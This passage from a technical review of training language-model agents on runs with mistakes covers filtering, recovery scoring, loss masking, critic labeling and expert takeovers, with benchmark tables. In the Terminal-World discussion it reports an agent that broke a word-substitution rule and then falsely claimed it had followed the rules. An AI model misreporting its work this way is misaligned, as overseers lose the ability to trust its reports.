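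| Same, without trials | 55.4% | – |
| Same, without self-correction | 56.2% | – |
| Same, without the filter | 56.4% | – |

The model fine-tuned on direct solutions scored 5.9 points lower than the model that also saw trials and corrections. Reinforcement learning improved both models but only narrowed the gap to 4.9 points. Gao and colleagues describe the direct-solution data in both results as gold-standard runs, and it appears to be the same data.

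A model that began with the direct solutions still finished 3 points ahead of one that went straight to reinforcement learning. Clean demonstrations led to higher task success than no demonstrations, but lower than demonstrations with exploration and repair. The order was the same for the 8B model in the satellite experiment.

It is less clear how much of the difference comes from recovery. The score after fine-tuning fell by 3.6 points without self-correction, 4.4 points without trials, and 3.4 points without the filter. These three changes are quite different but had nearly the same effect, so the score may be sensitive to data quality in general. On the hardest questions, leaving out self-correction had the largest effect, 6.6 points, but the percentages suggest there were 61 such questions, which makes the difference four answers.

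Trials also differ from mistakes. In the Alice run, the agent could have called the order tool with a sample name, learned that the tool needs a number, and then turned to Alice's order. It would have seen the same error message, but as the result of an experiment. In the two-state model, such trials lower ε because the agent makes fewer errors once it begins the task, but they do not necessarily raise r. Gao and colleagues found the largest improvement in failed tool calls, which fits this explanation.

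Examples of deliberate trials could give a student model some of what cleaning removes without showing it any real mistakes. They suit tools that only look things up. Trying out a tool that sends a payment is itself a mistake. For tools that can change data, Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated environment.

### Dropping failed runs also drops hard tasks

Developers more often discard whole failed runs than rewrite successful ones. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of discarding failed runs on agents that work through the command line. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 5,723 synthetic tasks once each, and about 2,300 of the runs passed their automatic tests. The researchers fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on different subsets of the runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

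| Training data | Number of runs | 8B, tasks solved | 14B, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Smaller set, successes and failures | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successes only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All runs, with failures penalized | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

The smaller mixed set, which is the same size as the set of successes, is an important control that the Nemotron-Terminal experiment lacked. Models trained on the successes did worse than models trained on this mixed set, but the margin at both 8B and 14B was only 2.3 points, or two of the 89 tasks. When each model had three attempts at every task, the difference was three tasks at 8B and two at 14B.

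Cheng and colleagues suggest that the failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more correction and recovery. Their experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the teacher attempted each task only once and discarding a failed run therefore removed its task from the training data. The student trained on the mixed set practiced on hard tasks that the success-only student never saw. It could have done better for that reason alone, even if no run had contained a repair.

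A success filter keeps many recoveries, since most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated contained one. Failed runs contain some repairs, but they also contain mistakes that the agent never overcame and long attempts to fix the wrong thing. Discarding them tests whether hard tasks and incomplete work are useful for training, not whether a student needs to see completed recoveries, because the students trained only on successful runs still saw plenty of them.

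Many of the discarded runs may not have been failures. The researchers had four language models review 300 of them, and by majority vote the models judged that 67.7 percent had completed the task. If that is right, the filter mostly removed good work that had missed some detail of the tests. But the models could be too generous, because they read only the record of the run. They might believe a false report, such as one that Cheng and colleagues describe. An agent had to fix a document's layout using only synonyms from a given list. It replaced other words too, saw the layout warnings disappear, and reported that it had followed the rules.

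Penalizing the failed runs gave the worst scores, one task lower than leaving them out. This method lowers the probability of every action in a failed run, including the correct ones. If an agent takes 20 correct actions and then saves the result under the wrong name, the student is trained to avoid all 21.

Agents trained with the failed runs kept in still got stuck. The project's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was once stuck in an unfinished text-entry command. It identified the problem, sent an end-of-file marker and then an interrupt, and repeated those two commands until time ran out. A student model trained on failed runs without masking may even learn such loops from its teacher.

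A better comparison would keep the tasks the same and change only the outcomes, for example by taking one successful and one failed run of every task. That requires some successes on the hardest tasks. The hints in *RS-Claw-Evolution* are one way to get them, as they raised the teacher's success rate to 57 and 52 percent on the two tasks it had never solved.

### Choosing runs that dip and recover

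Another approach is to keep only successful runs but to prefer those in which the agent got into trouble and out again. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TopoCurate*, did this for customer-service agents on τ²-bench. They compare several runs of the same task and merge steps that have nearly the same tool call and result. Each merged step v then gets a value Φ(v), the share of runs through it that ended in success. A run's recovery score is

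$$S_{\text{ref}}(\tau)=\sum_{t}\frac{\Phi(v_{t+k})-\Phi(v_t)}{k}$$

where the sum covers each point t at which the chance of success has dropped sharply, and k is the number of steps until it is restored. A run that falls to a 20 percent chance of success and climbs back to 80 percent in two steps earns 0.3. If the climb takes six steps, it earns 0.1.

This score can in principle detect mistakes that produce no error message, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Few runs that contain such a step will pass, so Φ drops. The error flags in *RS-Claw-Evolution* would miss such mistakes.

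Yang and colleagues combine the recovery score with an efficiency score, which penalizes redundant steps, and a diversity score, which favors unusual routes to success. They started with about 3,000 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept about 2,400. The table shows average success rates for an 8-billion-parameter student model.

| Scores used to choose among successful runs | Tasks solved |
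|---|---|
| None | 45.1% |
| Efficiency and diversity | 45.6% |
| Recovery and efficiency | 43.1% |
| Recovery and diversity | 43.5% |
| All three | 47.0% |

Adding the recovery score to the other two raised success by 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples of recovery are essential for resilience, but their results only weakly support this. The recovery score contributed the least of the three, and combining it with just one of the others produced a worse student than no selection. Small changes to the weights affected success about as much as adding the score did. Success fell to 46.1 and 45.2 percent in two variants that raised the weight on recovery from 0.3 to 0.4 and slightly adjusted the others.

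At equal data sizes, selecting trajectories with all three scores beat filtering by outcome alone. With 5 percent of the pool, the student solved 38.9 percent of tasks using the three scores and 31.2 percent using outcome alone. With 20 percent of the pool, it solved 44.8 and 40.5 percent, respectively. These comparisons do not isolate the recovery score, so the advantage could come mainly from the efficiency and diversity scores.

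If successful runs already contain enough recoveries, selecting runs by recovery score should have a small effect, because it only changes the proportion of runs with recoveries in a pool that already has some. The satellite experiment, by contrast, compared a training set with no mistakes to one with about 2.4 failed steps per run. The first few examples of recovery may matter much more than additional ones.

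Fine-tuning on the selected data raised the rate at which agents corrected themselves from about 0.15 to 0.28 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the agent helps a customer fix a phone, but success rose only from 41.8 to 43.5 percent. Some of the additional corrections may have fixed one problem and left another, which would fit Duan and colleagues' findings on partial repairs.

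## Keeping mistakes in view without training on them

Filtering whole runs leaves mistakes in the runs that are kept, and a student model trained on those runs still learns to produce each wrong action. Loss masking prevents this by excluding the wrong actions from the training loss while keeping them in the model's context. Masking is simple once the mistakes are labeled, but labeling them correctly is much harder.

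### The masked objective

Ordinary fine-tuning adds up the log-probability of every recorded action. Masking gives each step a switch, m_t, which is 0 for a mistaken step and 1 for any other:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, h_t)$$

The history h_t still contains every earlier step, including those with m_t = 0. Training code already uses such a switch to avoid training on tool output, so masking mistakes only adds a rule for turning off some of the model's own text.

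Suppose an agent has to rename the column `amt` to `amount` in a data file that is under version control.

| Step | Action | Output | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `head -1 sales.csv` | `date,amt` | 1 |
| 2 | `sed 's/amt/amount/' sales.csv > sales.csv; wc -l sales.csv` | `0 sales.csv` | 0 |
| 3 | `git checkout sales.csv` | `Updated 1 path from the index` | 1 |
| 4 | `sed -i 's/amt/amount/' sales.csv` | None | 1 |

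Step 2 destroys the data, because the command line empties the file before the editing program can read it. The only sign of this is a line count of zero. The masked loss for the run is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_1 \mid I,h_1) - \log \pi_\theta(a_3 \mid I,h_3) - \log \pi_\theta(a_4 \mid I,h_4)$$

The tokens in the task, the outputs and the destructive command are not training targets. But h_3 includes that command and the zero, so training makes `git checkout` more likely in the situation where it is needed.

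The masked tokens still affect training indirectly. The gradient from step 3 passes back through the model's internal representation of step 2, so training changes how the model reads the mistake without teaching it to write the mistake. *ACC* (2026), which presents a method for training on long contexts, describes this effect for tool output and argues that the signal is strong for the next action and much weaker for actions many turns later. If so, a student will learn less from a repair that comes long after the mistake.

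Masking also differs from punishment in that it leaves the probability of the destructive command roughly where it was, so a student that already tended to write that command may keep doing so. The masked run doesn't show the student what to do instead after step 1. Deleting steps 2 and 3 would show this, because `sed -i` would then directly follow the first look at the file, but the student would never see a file restored.

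### Labels from error messages

The easiest way to find mistakes is to use the errors that the environment reports. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes a 30-billion-parameter agent model called ROME, masks every turn whose tool call triggers an error, such as a wrong argument type, a syntax error or a timeout. The stated purpose is to keep training stable, because failed turns add noise to the updates and reinforce common failures. ROME's loss is divided by the number of unmasked tokens, so each remaining step in a run with many errors counts for more than it would in a clean run of the same length. A second mask removes turns that have little to do with the current subtask.

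ROME solved 57.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model of the same size, solved 46.3 percent. The two models were trained differently in nearly every way, and *Let It Flow* doesn't compare training with and without the error mask, so its claim about stability has no direct support.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a narrower rule, masking only the turns that caused a formatting error in 6,548 successful runs by the student itself. The whole round of fine-tuning raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from about 11 to about 20 percent, so the gain can't be attributed to the mask alone.

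Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, did isolate it. Their students learned to fix software bugs from about 18,000 runs by a much larger model. Roughly 14,000 runs had fixed the bug, and the other 4,000 had found the right files but failed to fix it. A set of text patterns picks out error messages, and the training code masks the action before each one. It makes an exception for errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files. (The paper's introduction lists failing tests among the errors to mask, but its description of the method exempts them.)

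The exception is important because an error message is often the intended result. For example, a programmer trying to reproduce a crash succeeds when the program crashes. Masking that step would leave the student with no example of how to diagnose the bug.

Tao and colleagues tested masking with and without a curriculum that moves from short runs to long ones. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student model solved.

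| Training | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| Masking | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| Curriculum | 40.2% | 50.4% |
| Both | 42.2% | 52.6% |

Masking raised scores by 2.0 to 3.0 points (10 to 15 tasks) in all four comparisons. Any one of these gains could be luck, but their agreement makes a real benefit likely. Tao and colleagues say that masking also improves error recovery, but these scores are not enough to confirm this, because a student that only made fewer bad calls would also solve more tasks.

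Even with exceptions, a rule based on error messages can mask the wrong step. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the website built in the wrong directory, the rule would mask the version-control command that revealed the problem and train the student on the twenty or so steps that made it worse. In the spreadsheet example, the rule would mask nothing, because a line count of zero is not an error message.

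A slow server can cause a timeout even when the call was correct. Some mistakes also never appear in the log. *Let It Flow* reports that a non-negligible fraction of expert demonstrations pass their tests despite logical errors. It uses separate filters to remove these demonstrations because the error mask cannot detect such errors.

### Labels from a teacher

A language model that reads the run can catch mistakes that produce no error message. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called STeP, in which a teacher model does this while the student works. In one example, the student is shopping for a beige bath brush and selects green, and the website shows no error. The teacher marks the step as wrong, writes a first-person reflection on the original request, and clicks beige.

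The student is LLaMA2-7B-chat, and the teacher is the much larger Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on half of their successful expert runs, about 2,800, so that it could attempt the tasks. They then had it work on the remaining tasks under the teacher's supervision. After dropping runs with too many errors, they had 708 successful runs with corrections. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on these 708 runs and the same half of the expert runs, masking the reasoning and action of every step the teacher had marked wrong.

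They tested it on online shopping (WebShop), household chores in a text world (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (SciWorld). Scores run from 0 to 1. "Familiar" tasks resemble the training tasks and "new" ones do not.

| Training data | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | SciWorld, familiar | SciWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 |
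| All the expert runs | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 |
| Half, plus corrected runs | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| Same, with masking | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 |

Adding the corrected runs raised the average from 0.624 to 0.665, and masking then raised it only to 0.672. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, too, including mistakes helped the students more than masking them did. But STeP's corrected runs also contain written reflections and situations that the student itself had reached, so the mistakes may not account for all of the gain.

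Masking produced a small gain on average, but its effects on particular sets of tasks were large and went in both directions. With masking, the student completed 14 fewer of the 140 familiar household tasks but scored 0.084 higher on new science tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do little harm in the household tasks, which lets a student trained without masking explore more. Chance could also explain much of the variation, and the results give little reason to expect masking to help on another task.

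### Labels from a critic

Having a teacher watch every step as it happens is expensive. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) instead labels finished runs, to make use of the failed ones that developers normally discard. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads a whole run at once without being told whether it succeeded, and marks each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then masks only the harmful steps of the failed runs. Labeling 5,000 runs cost $660.

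The runs came from SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 attempts to fix software bugs, 61 percent of which failed. The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which solved 7.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified before training. The table shows its score after training on different sets, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in seven attempts.

| Training runs | Average score | Solved at least once |
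|---|---|---|
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failed, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Both, no masking | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, failed runs masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, all runs masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The student learned a great deal from failed runs alone, presumably because most of their steps were sound. Adding failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score by 2.4 points without masking and raised it by 1.3 points with masking. The share of tasks solved at least once stayed at 45.8 percent, so adding the masked failures seems to have made the student more reliable without widening the range of bugs it could fix.

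That 1.3-point gain is the main argument for the method, but it is fragile. Slinko and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. But they also trained three students on the same unmasked failed runs, changing only the random seed, and these scored 27.7, 28.8 and 29.1 percent, a spread of 1.4 points, which is slightly more than the gain itself. The combined set was also twice as large as the successful set. SWE-smith contains nearly 10,000 successful runs, so a useful control to test whether size explained the gain would have added 5,000 more successes instead of 5,000 masked failures.

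The best-replicated comparison uses only failed runs. Two students trained with masking scored 29.5 and 29.8 percent, higher than all three trained without it. If masking had no effect, those two would still have the highest scores one time in ten.

The critic was often wrong. On 444 steps that the researchers labeled by hand, it flagged only 28 percent of the harmful ones, and 40 percent of the steps it flagged were not harmful. It flagged 7.1 percent of steps in the failed runs. If its error rates were the same there, about 15 of every 100 steps were harmful. The critic masked about 4 of those 15 and left about 11 for the student to copy. It also masked about 3 steps that were not harmful.

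Masking flagged steps in the successful runs too lowered the score from 32.2 to 29.4 percent, although the critic had flagged only 4.1 percent of the steps in those runs. Random variation may explain some of the drop. Another likely reason is that the critic compares each step with the shortest correct path it can find. In a successful run, a detour from that path may have been how the agent found the answer.

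The same standard works poorly for recovery, because a repair is never on the shortest correct path. Under the paper's three labels, a repair is at best unnecessary, in which case the student still trains on it, and a strict critic could label it harmful. A blog post on the method, JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, lists a fourth label for steps that recover from an earlier error, which would avoid the problem.

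The post includes a labeled run in which the choice of rule changes which steps count as mistakes. At step 4, the agent began editing code before it had reproduced the bug, against its instructions, and the labelers called this a mistake. At step 5, it wrote a test script with one faulty line, which they did not count as a mistake because the rest was correct. The agent fixed the line at step 7. ROME's rule would probably keep step 4 instead, because it caused no error, and mask step 5 if the script crashed.

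JetBrains Research describes the critic's strictness as something to tune for each dataset. A stricter critic keeps more harmful steps out of the loss but also removes more useful ones. *Traverse* (2026), on agents that search the web, masks flawed turns to keep the rest of a run, which involves the same choice about strictness.

Labels are certain only when the people who prepare the data insert the mistakes themselves. *Searching Videos as Trees* deliberately adds turns into the wrong branch, so it is known which turns those are. *AskToAct* (2025), which trains models to ask users for missing details before calling a tool, puts special markers around each inserted error and masks everything between them. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) avoids labeling by keeping some runs with recoverable failures and training on everything the model wrote, including the mistakes.

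### A gain over copying is not a gain over deletion

JetBrains Research considered removing the mistaken steps, but preferred masking because deletion creates situations that never occurred. That argument is reasonable, but the team did not test it, and neither did Tao and colleagues or Chen and colleagues. They compared masking with training on every action, or with leaving out whole runs.

This is a serious gap, because masking and deletion both provide the benefit that these comparisons measure. Either method would stop the student from learning the destructive command in the spreadsheet example. They differ in what the student learns from the steps around it. Masking should improve the recovery rate r more, and deletion may reduce the error rate ε more. A gain of two or three points over unmasked training doesn't show which effect is larger.

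A fair test would use the same runs and labels to train one student with the labeled steps masked and another with them deleted. A third student could train on both versions of every run, since the two lessons do not conflict. All three should then restart from the same saved mistakes.

### Why masking mattered less for small models

Ye and colleagues found masking unnecessary for small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, while Tao, Slinko and their colleagues report gains for agents. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because masking also added 2 to 4 points for the small models on one set of hard problems when false starts were rare, about as much as it did in *SWE-Lego*. It hardly changed their average over all tests, but that average includes many problems the models solved almost perfectly anyway.

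Some disagreement remains, particularly at high error rates, where masking did not help the small models. Nobody has tested why, so the following explanations are inferences from how the data were made.

A teacher's mistakes tend to repeat, unlike the random false starts in the arithmetic problems, so a wrong action can become the one a student is most likely to copy. The teacher in *SWE-Lego* often entered text instead of line numbers in its file viewer, or requested lines past the end of the file, until Tao and colleagues had software correct such calls. Repeated training on the same data could make the problem worse. *SWE-Lego* trained its students on each run four times, which gave them a chance to memorize particular errors.

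Copying a mistake also harms an agent more than it harms a small model, because a bad command uses up a turn and may damage a file, while a small model's false start wastes only a few words. Of the agent studies, STeP is the closest to the arithmetic setting, because a correction immediately follows each marked mistake, and it found almost no average benefit from masking.

Slinko and colleagues found that masking gained 1.2 points when the training set contained only failed runs, and 3.7 points when they mixed the same masked runs with successful ones. If masking helped mainly by keeping the student from learning to make mistakes and carry on without correcting them, the gain should have been largest with failed runs alone. Either that is not the main reason masking helps, or the scores are too noisy to show it.

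The explanation based on repetition is the easiest to check. Researchers could make two versions of one set of agent runs, inserting mistakes at the same fixed rate but repeating the same few errors in one version and varying them in the other. They could then train on each version with and without masking the mistakes. If repetition is what makes copying harmful, masking should help much more in the version with repeated errors.

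## Teaching corrections from the learner's own mistakes

Masking lets a student see its teacher's mistakes without copying them, but the student will make different mistakes once it works alone. A small model that keeps rereading the same file gains little from training on examples of a large model fixing a mistyped path. DAgger avoids this mismatch by having the student act and the teacher label the resulting situations with the correct action. Adapting it to language-model agents requires compromises, because their histories are long and it is hard to tell whether a correction is good.

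### Asking a teacher about every step

Applied directly, DAgger would have a teacher model propose an action for every history the student reaches. If the student emptied the spreadsheet file from the earlier example, the next training pair would have the emptied file in its history and `git checkout` as its target action.

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* gives two practical objections to this. One is the extra computation. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already read, so at each turn of its own run it processes only the new text. A teacher answering questions about another model's run starts with a fresh context each time and has to process the whole history again. In a hypothetical run of 50 turns with 1,000 tokens each, the teacher would read 1,275,000 tokens instead of 50,000. This is the weaker objection,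 because software that stores the shared part of the history can avoid most of the repeated processing.

The labels are also hard to check. Nobody carries out the teacher's proposed actions, so there is no finished run of them to test. If the teacher suggests restoring the wrong version of a file, nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

Such bad labels may be common, because correcting a student from any position it gets into is often harder than doing the task, as Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) point out in *Better Than Your Teacher*. In their example, the student is a household agent that has to heat a mug. If it has put the wrong object in the microwave, the teacher must first take that object out, a step that no ordinary demonstration would include.

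### Letting the teacher finish the run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, get around both problems by letting the teacher take over partway and finish the task. They call the resulting runs on-policy expert corrections. For tasks that involve fixing software bugs, the procedure is as follows:

1. The software picks a switching point at random, from turn 0 to turn 30.
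2. The student works on the bug until that turn. If it submits an answer earlier, the researchers discard the run.
3. The teacher takes over and works until it submits a fix. The software rewrites the history in the teacher's usual format, and nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote it.
4. The researchers keep the run only if the fix passes all the tests and the run contains no long repetitions.
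5. The student trains on the teacher's steps, with its own steps masked.

The teacher has to process the student's history only once, and every run ends in a fix that tests can check, but the method loses DAgger's guarantee. After the switch, the teacher's actions determine what happens next, so the data cover fewer of the situations the student would reach alone. The test filter also removes any run in which the student did damage that the teacher could not repair.

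In one training run, a program that checks configuration files was failing to apply a list of exclusions. The student read three source files, mostly in 50-line pieces, and then began rereading two of them. The teacher took over, read the last two pieces, and worked out that the program accepted exclusions only as a single string. It wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code and tested the result. Because the student hadn't damaged anything, this run can teach a student when to stop reading and start working, but not how to repair a broken file.

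The larger student, with 32 billion parameters, had already trained on 2,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also its teacher. The table shows its scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 ordinary demonstrations | 34.4% |
| 3,000 ordinary demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
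| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

With nearly equal numbers of runs, models trained on the mixtures solved more of the 500 tasks than models trained on ordinary demonstrations, by 23 tasks in the smaller comparison and 20 in the larger. These are useful gains, but both comparisons rely on the same 961 takeover runs, so the second does little to confirm the first. Differences of this size can also come from the test setup. Another 32-billion-parameter model, trained only on ordinary demonstrations, scored 40.2 percent in its developers' evaluation and 36.4 percent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

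With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the reported relative gain over ordinary demonstrations was 14 percent. The finished model solved 20.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. In both settings, the best results required keeping some ordinary demonstrations in the training data.

If takeovers help by showing the teacher recovering from the student's mistakes, later takeovers should help more, because the student has had more time to make mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues tested this with three sets of 372 takeover runs, each set mixed with 372 demonstrations. The larger student scored 31.0 percent when the teacher took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4 percent for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6 percent for turns 16 to 30. Scores rose with later takeovers, as expected, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks.

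### When the student trains on its own steps

Lauffer and colleagues also trained each student on runs it had completed alone and in which it had passed every test. The smaller student improved little, if at all, and the larger one got much worse. They then removed the two safeguards from the takeover method, one at a time. The smaller student's scores are from SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks from the same source.

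| Training | 7B, SWE-bench Lite | 32B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Takeover method | 17.0% | 40.0% |
| Without masking the student's steps | 17.0% | 31.8% |
| Without the repetition filter | 11.0% | 36.4% |

Masking raised the larger student's score by 8.2 points, far more than the 2 to 3 points that Tao and colleagues gained from masking mistakes. But the takeover method masks everything the student wrote, not only the steps that caused an error. Training the student on its own steps reinforces what it already does, including its recurring mistakes. That could explain the larger gain, but not why the smaller student scored no lower without masking.

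The repetition filter removes a run if the agent takes an identical action three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. It removed only 8.5 percent of the smaller student's runs and 3.6 percent of the larger student's, but leaving them in lowered the students' scores by 6 and 3.6 points respectively. The removed runs had all passed their tests, because some bugs are easy enough to fix despite a long detour. This kind of cleaning helped, but it removes whole runs and does not delete mistakes from the runs it keeps.

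The filter may not have worked exactly as described. In the configuration-file example, the student makes more than 20 file-reading calls in a row before the teacher takes over. The published rule should have excluded that run from the training set.

There is no sign that these takeovers taught the larger student to break out of its own loops. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort that student's failed runs by cause. Going by its percentages, about 40 runs ended in a loop before further training, 28 after 3,000 ordinary demonstrations, and 29 after the best mixture that included takeovers. The takeovers' advantage in solved tasks must therefore have come from something other than fewer loops.

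### How far students drift from their teachers

The case for training on student histories depends on those histories differing from the teacher's. To measure the difference, Lauffer and colleagues ran two students and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 times each on ten bug-fixing tasks. Both students had trained on Claude's demonstrations. At every turn, a text-embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers summarized the student's lists by their mean μ_S and covariance Σ_S, did the same for the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance between them:

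$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the averages of the two sets of histories move apart, and the second grows as their spreads become less alike. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept rising slowly after that. The curves for the two students were similar, so the larger model did not stay closer to its teacher. Two samples of Claude's own runs stayed close together throughout, which shows that two sets of long runs don't always drift apart like this.

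This is good evidence that students trained on demonstrations end up with unfamiliar histories, at least on these ten tasks. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because a student that fixes a bug in a different but equally good way also moves away from the teacher. Lauffer and colleagues measured only students trained on ordinary demonstrations, so it is unknown whether takeovers reduce the distance.

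### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, the teacher proposes an action. With probability β the software carries out the teacher's action, and otherwise the student's. Either way, the teacher's proposal becomes the training target for that history. The probability β starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 and then 0.6 over five rounds of 512 tasks each.

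Because β never falls below 0.6, the student rarely acts alone for long. At β = 0.6, it has only a 1 percent chance of taking any given five turns in a row. Mistakes that develop over many turns, such as spending twenty steps building a website in the wrong directory, will rarely appear in this data unless the teacher makes them too.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. The table gives their scores on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and the teacher's probabilities serve as a score for each word fragment the student writes.

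| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One takeover per run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Training on turn-by-turn mixing beat training on the teacher's own successful runs by 4.4 points for the 4B model and 6.4 points for the 8B model. The single-takeover version also did better than the successful runs. This result, from different models and tasks, supports the finding by Lauffer and colleagues.

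The comparison with the successful runs is uneven. Students in that condition trained on only the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests. The mixed runs only had to end in a valid submission, so that set had more runs and included harder tasks. A further experiment with the 4B student used the same amount of data in both conditions. On a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, training on successful runs peaked at 20 percent and then fell to 19, while training on mixed runs reached 26. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, but the inclusion of unsolved tasks still might.

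The paper also measures how differently the student and teacher would act in the same situation, which the distance between histories cannot show. The 4B student attempted 100 tasks alone, and the researchers calculated the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_e) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}{\pi_e(a\mid h)}$$

over the histories h that the student reached, where π_θ is the student, π_e is the teacher and a is the next word fragment. The value is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. With training on successful runs, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose again to 0.126. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. The rise is what imitation-learning theory predicts for a student that keeps getting better at reproducing demonstrations. DAgger's bound depends on disagreement in just these situations, so this is more relevant evidence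 than a similarity score for texts.

The evidence on recovery is much weaker. The paper concludes that its method improves recovery, but it never tests this by restarting the agents from a mistake. The conclusion relies on a language model's sorting of failed runs by cause. When the 4B student was trained on successful runs, 30.5 percent of its runs that ended without a submission were stuck in a loop, compared with 22.7 percent after mixing. But only about 2 percent of all runs ended without a submission, so these shares amount to roughly three runs and two runs. The difference was more substantial among wrong submissions, where syntax and runtime errors accounted for 20.3 percent after training on successful runs and 15.9 percent after mixing. The student may have repaired more of its errors or made fewer.

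### Errors that stay hidden

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of error recovery and a training set for it, using agents that operate a simulated office computer with 17 applications. The agents work through long chains of ordinary tasks. An agent might have to look up a figure in one application and use it to place an order in another, so a wrong figure leads to a wrong order.

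The researchers first turned each chain into a program and ran it to get the correct value at every stage. Six agents then attempted the tasks. The software compared each failed run with the correct values to find the root cause, the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. For the test set, people checked these labels and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so every test history contains exactly one root cause.

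In 619 labeled failures, the median delay between the root cause and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In one run, the user asked for their usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent reported success. In 60 percent of the failures where the error became clear at all, it became clear at the last step. Because these agents had no warning to respond to, they could have saved the run only by checking their earlier work unprompted.

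For the test, the software replays a failed run up to a chosen point, between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, and an agent continues from there without a warning. Each agent takes over its own failures. The results were poor:

- GPT-5.5 did best. In its best case, a takeover 20 steps after the root cause, it completed 25.5 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts.
- Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7 percent, although it noticed errors more often than the others, in up to 44 percent of cases.
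- Kimi-K3 completed 66.9 percent of ordinary tasks from a fresh start, but noticed at most 18.5 percent of its own earlier errors.
- None of the three open models built for or adapted to computer use exceeded 6.4 percent.

Each agent faces only tasks it has already failed, so stronger agents get harder tests than weaker ones, and these figures don't rank them fairly. GPT-5.5 failed so rarely that it supplied only 69 of the 2,250 test states, spread over six takeover points.

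Noticing an inherited error helped agents only slightly. On average across agents, 15.6 percent of attempts succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2 percent when it didn't. Dokme and colleagues similarly found that telling agents about a mistake made little difference unless the agents also got a plan for repairing it.

Hu and colleagues used their labels to compare natural errors with those in two older training sets, based on 100 runs from each.

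| Data | Source of the errors | Share that are execution errors |
|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Recovery* | Agents' own failures | 19.1% |
| AgentNet | Slips by human demonstrators | 84.3% |
| GUI-Reflection | Errors inserted into successful runs | 71.2% |

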